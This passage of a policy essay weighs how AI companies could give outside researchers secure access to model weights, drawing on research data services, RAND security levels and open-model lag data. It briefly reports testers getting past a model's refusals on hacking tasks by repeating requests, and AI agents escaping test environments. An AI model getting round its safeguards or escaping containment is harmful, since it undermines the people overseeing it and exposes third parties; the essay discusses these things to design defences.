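| Refusals | The company gives reasons by a deadline, and the researcher can appeal | Forms and evidence | Whether the security risk is real |

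The European Union is following a similar plan. Its regulation imposes the main duties, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical requirements for secure processing environments.

Australia also combined principles with rules, but it put most of the burden on custodians that wanted to share data and almost none on those that refused. A law on weight access should do more to regulate refusals. It should also keep the list of rules short, since King warned that moving complicated requirements from an Act to a code doesn't simplify them.

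A safe harbour would make compulsory access fairer to the company. A company that had followed the regulator's standard wouldn't be legally liable if a researcher still misused the model. The safe harbour wouldn't compensate the company for stolen weights, so it would still have a strong commercial reason to protect them. The company should lose the safe harbour if it knew the standard no longer worked and said nothing.

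The regulator's technical standard should expire after perhaps two years unless the regulator tests and renews it, which would address the critics' complaint about changing risks. A company should also be able to use a different method if it can show the regulator that the method protects the weights at least as well. Otherwise a company that invented a safer way to record activations would have to wait for the next edition of the standard before letting researchers use that method.

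## Differences between confidential records and model weights

Even the best rules from research data services could protect a frontier model poorly, because confidential records and model weights cause different kinds of harm and attract different thieves. Some differences make weights easier to protect. For example, their use doesn't require patients' consent, and they lose value as better models appear.

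### Who gets hurt

A leaked health record hurts the person it describes. Her employer may learn of her illness, and she can't replace her diagnosis the way she could a stolen password. But a custodian that knows which file leaked can at least warn the people in it.

Anyone who obtains a leaked model can use its abilities. The company that owns it loses money, but the worst harm may fall on strangers, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the model. Nobody can identify these strangers in advance to warn them.

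RAND's (2024) report on protecting model weights lists only two other things a thief would need to use them: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

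A data custodian can also judge the worst case fairly well from the column headings in its files, whereas an AI company has to guess what outsiders could do with a model, including things nobody has tested yet.

### Misuse inside the environment

A researcher who looks up her neighbour in a secure service violates the neighbour's privacy, but she learns only what the file contains. A model can answer questions nobody has asked it before. A visitor could ask it for help with a weapon, memorise the important part of the answer and leave. No file would pass through the airlock, so the output checker would have nothing to inspect.

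Customers can try this too, but the company filters their requests and the model's responses. Researchers may need a version without those filters, or may weaken the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The model's own refusals are a poor substitute for the filters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused to attempt hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

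Bloomfield and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed controls for pathogen data, where the danger also lies in what someone could learn to do. They suggest software that scores the risk of each job before it runs, then stops the most dangerous jobs or sends them to a person. It would also flag odd behaviour, such as a surge of downloads in the week before a user leaves her employer. They warn that the scoring would block legitimate work if it produced too many false alarms.

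An AI company could choose its precautions according to what each project needs to see.

| Project | What the researchers need | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The three academics' study of false answers | Activations on 10,000 factual prompts | Approve the prompts beforehand and allow no free conversation |
| A test of whether the model could help make a pathogen | Answers to dangerous questions | Grade the answers inside the environment and show most of the team only the scores |
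| A search for unexpected behaviour | Long, unplanned conversations | Screen every exchange as it happens |

These precautions have drawbacks. A team that sees only scores can't tell when the grader has made a mistake, so one or two specially vetted members should read a sample of the answers. Screening live conversations would show the screeners what a critic is investigating, so they, like the staff who check the logs, should not share what they learn with the model's developers.

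Restricting a visitor's questions in a secure room would protect nobody if she could get the same help from an open-weight model at home.

### The attackers each service expects

For its report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. The levels give a rough scale for comparing the threats.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
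|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
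| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight layers |

The economist's laboratory mainly defends against insiders, a threat that RAND's scheme first includes at SL3. Its thin clients, locked door and output checks make it harder for an approved person to take records away. These measures don't show that the laboratory meets SL3, which has dozens of other requirements. The Census Bureau's published material for researchers about the laboratory also doesn't describe any defence against a foreign intelligence service.

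States do steal personal records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the background-investigation files of about 21.5 million people. But those files identified people with access to secrets. Records of workers at closed factories, with the names removed, would be worth much less to a spy. The stolen weights of a frontier model could save a rival government the cost of training its own.

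A government also has many ways to get model weights. RAND lists 38 attack methods, including bribery, extortion, getting its own candidate hired and using access that the organisation has approved. It adds that a state can reuse its hacking tools, so each further attack costs much less than the first. A programme for outside researchers would give a state more people to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

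RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that restrictive software can ease this conflict. The academics, for example, could use the company's recording tool without counting towards the limit, provided the tool keeps the weights from them.

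RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top level of the scale, was "currently not possible". In August 2026 it proposed isolated data centres meant to reach that level, but only for a finished model that answers questions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a detailed standard, says that frontier development needs rules that suit each use, preserve productivity and can change over time. There is still little reason to think that visitors could write new code next to the weights without helping a determined state.

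The company's know-how is harder to contain than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, points out that knowledge of how to build models is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A patient's diagnosis can leak in the same way. An evaluator who attends company meetings may therefore leave with more valuable secrets than an academic who has spent months studying activations, even though the academic's project sounds more intrusive.

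### A protected object that can act

Hospital records can't move themselves, but a model running as an agent can write programs, send messages and use other computers. In 2026, AI agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions one such case, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

An AI company therefore has to contain the model as well as the visitor. In the Five Safes, the model counts as "data", but a model running as an agent also behaves like a user. After testing its design against a dishonest researcher, the company should test it again on the assumption that the model will try to escape.

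The academics' project is easy to contain because the model only has to answer one question at a time. The company can switch off the model's tools and disconnect the machines from everything else. A team studying how agents behave needs the model to have tools, so its environment would have to include imitation websites, email accounts and databases. It would also need separate logs for the researchers' actions and the agent's, so that investigators could later tell which of them took each action.

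Fine-tuning adds to the uncertainty, because tests in which the original model never tried to leave its environment are weaker evidence about a version the academics have altered. The company should isolate the altered version just as strictly even if it trusts the academics completely.

### A small risk repeated a hundred times

Suppose that each project carries a 0.3 per cent chance of losing the protected object, which is the highest risk consistent with 1,000 clean projects. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one loss in 100 projects is

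1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 per cent. A company that accepted 40 projects a year would reach 100 in two and a half years.

| Projects | Chance of at least one loss at 0.3% each | At 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 10% |

A statistical agency could reasonably accept the 26 per cent chance of at least one loss in return for 100 useful studies. Suppose each project uses its own extract, which covers 5,000 people without their names and contains only the columns the project needs. On average, 100 projects would lead to 0.3 losses, exposing the records of 1,500 people. Anyone whose record leaked would have a real grievance, but most of them would be hard to identify, and one leak would leave the other 99 extracts safe.

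Every project on a frontier model puts the same weights at risk, and the company has no de-identified version to offer instead, so a single theft gives away the whole model. Some data services have also put a full set of records at risk at once, since one of the UK Biobank listings advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

To reduce the risk over 100 projects to 1 per cent, the company would need a rate of about 0.01 per cent per project, 30 times lower. It could never demonstrate that rate from its record alone, because doing so would take about 30,000 projects without a loss. It would have to rely on the design of its system and on repeated attempts by hired attackers to break it.

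The 0.3 per cent figure may be badly wrong for weights, because it comes from an imaginary service's clean record. It could be too low, since a frontier model attracts stronger attackers, who can try again through another project. RAND makes a similar point about its own ratings, which estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. The projects also wouldn't be independent if they all used the same recording tool.

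The figure could also be too high, because the economist can see the records she is supposed to protect, while an academic who wanted to steal the weights would first have to get past the recording tool.

There is little evidence on how often outsiders given access to model weights would steal them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. In 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and somebody posted it online about a week later. That leak is a strong warning about licensed downloads, but it doesn't show how often someone would steal a model through a remote service.

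The company should also compare the added risk with the risk it already runs. Suppose its own staff and outside hackers create a 20 per cent chance of losing the model over the same two and a half years. Adding 100 research projects, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of losing it, would raise the total to about 41 per cent, which few people would accept. If each project's risk were 0.01 per cent, the total would be about 21 per cent. At that level, refusing researchers would make the model only slightly safer, and the company could gain more by improving its ordinary security.

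### Consent, ownership and copies

Model weights don't have data subjects in the way health records do. NHS England had to pause the Foresight model when doctors' representatives questioned the use of patients' records, and UK Biobank's half a million volunteers can withdraw at any time. An AI company can let the academics study its model without asking a comparable group for permission. It still has duties to anyone whose private information the model memorised, and to customers if the research uses their conversations. The academics' factual prompts wouldn't involve customers.

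A model also usually has one owner. The economist may need approval from a state government as well as the Census Bureau, and under Australia's 2022 Act any one of several custodians could block a request. A company can decide alone whether to approve a project, which should make access faster, but it has more to gain from refusing than a statistical agency does.

Weights are also easier to keep in one place than confidential records. The files are too large to copy out unnoticed over a connection with limited bandwidth, and the company can limit the number of copies from the beginning. UK Biobank, by contrast, had already sent data to about 1,500 institutions before it tried to bring its researchers onto one platform.

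### How quickly weights lose value

A census answer may stay sensitive for the rest of a person's life, but a model's weights lose value once competitors can download a model that is just as good, which now happens within months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index that combines many tests of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to cyber skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate for Chinese models, many of which have open weights.

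| Source | Date | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Chinese models, if restrictions bite | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
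| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because they measure different things. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen during most of 2025. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese models to fall further behind because of American export controls on chips and closed developers' new defences against distillation.

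According to Epoch AI, open models take an average of four months to match closed ones. If newcomers had to wait as long for access to a closed model as they do at the Census Bureau, an open model would match it several weeks before they could start work.

A model can remain dangerous after its commercial value falls. One that could help someone attack a hospital in January could still do so in July. But by July, the attacker might be able to download an equally capable model, so stealing this one would add less danger. Defenders might also have fixed some of the weaknesses it could exploit. AISI describes the gap before equally capable models can be downloaded as time for defenders to prepare.

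A restricted model's dangerous abilities may already be publicly available in another model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A company would protect very little by restricting access to an older model with the same ability.

### Whether the comparison is too cautious

One could conclude that secure research services are the wrong precedent for most models. RAND says guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The same reasoning partly applies when a different but equally dangerous model is public.

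In one of AISI's tests, for example, a model has to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On this evidence, Anthropic could have given the academics much freer access to Opus 4.5 that summer without adding much to the danger of cyberattacks. It might still have refused in order to protect its architecture or its business, but it would have had a weaker claim to be protecting the public.

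Most released models are older than that, and making academics wait months for a background check before studying one would waste time. But a match in cyber skills isn't enough by itself. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so an open model that equals a closed one at hacking may still contain far less knowledge about viruses.

The case for caution is much stronger for the most capable models. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded came in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable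 than the best closed American models.

The published delays may also be too short. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, because they have qualities that tests don't capture. But if a thief published the newest model's weights, anyone could download them immediately, and defenders would lose the months they had been counting on.

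People disagree about how much those months matter. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The critic's point is more persuasive when a model has just leaked and the hospital has had no time to prepare, while Delangue's is more persuasive once defenders have used an equally capable model for several months.

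The company could therefore relax its controls on each model as open rivals catch up. Relaxing them after a fixed period, such as six months after release, would be a poor rule, because the time open models take to catch up varies between abilities and may grow. A safer rule would be to run the same tests of dangerous abilities on the closed model and the best open one, and to relax the controls only when the open model does about as well on all of them.
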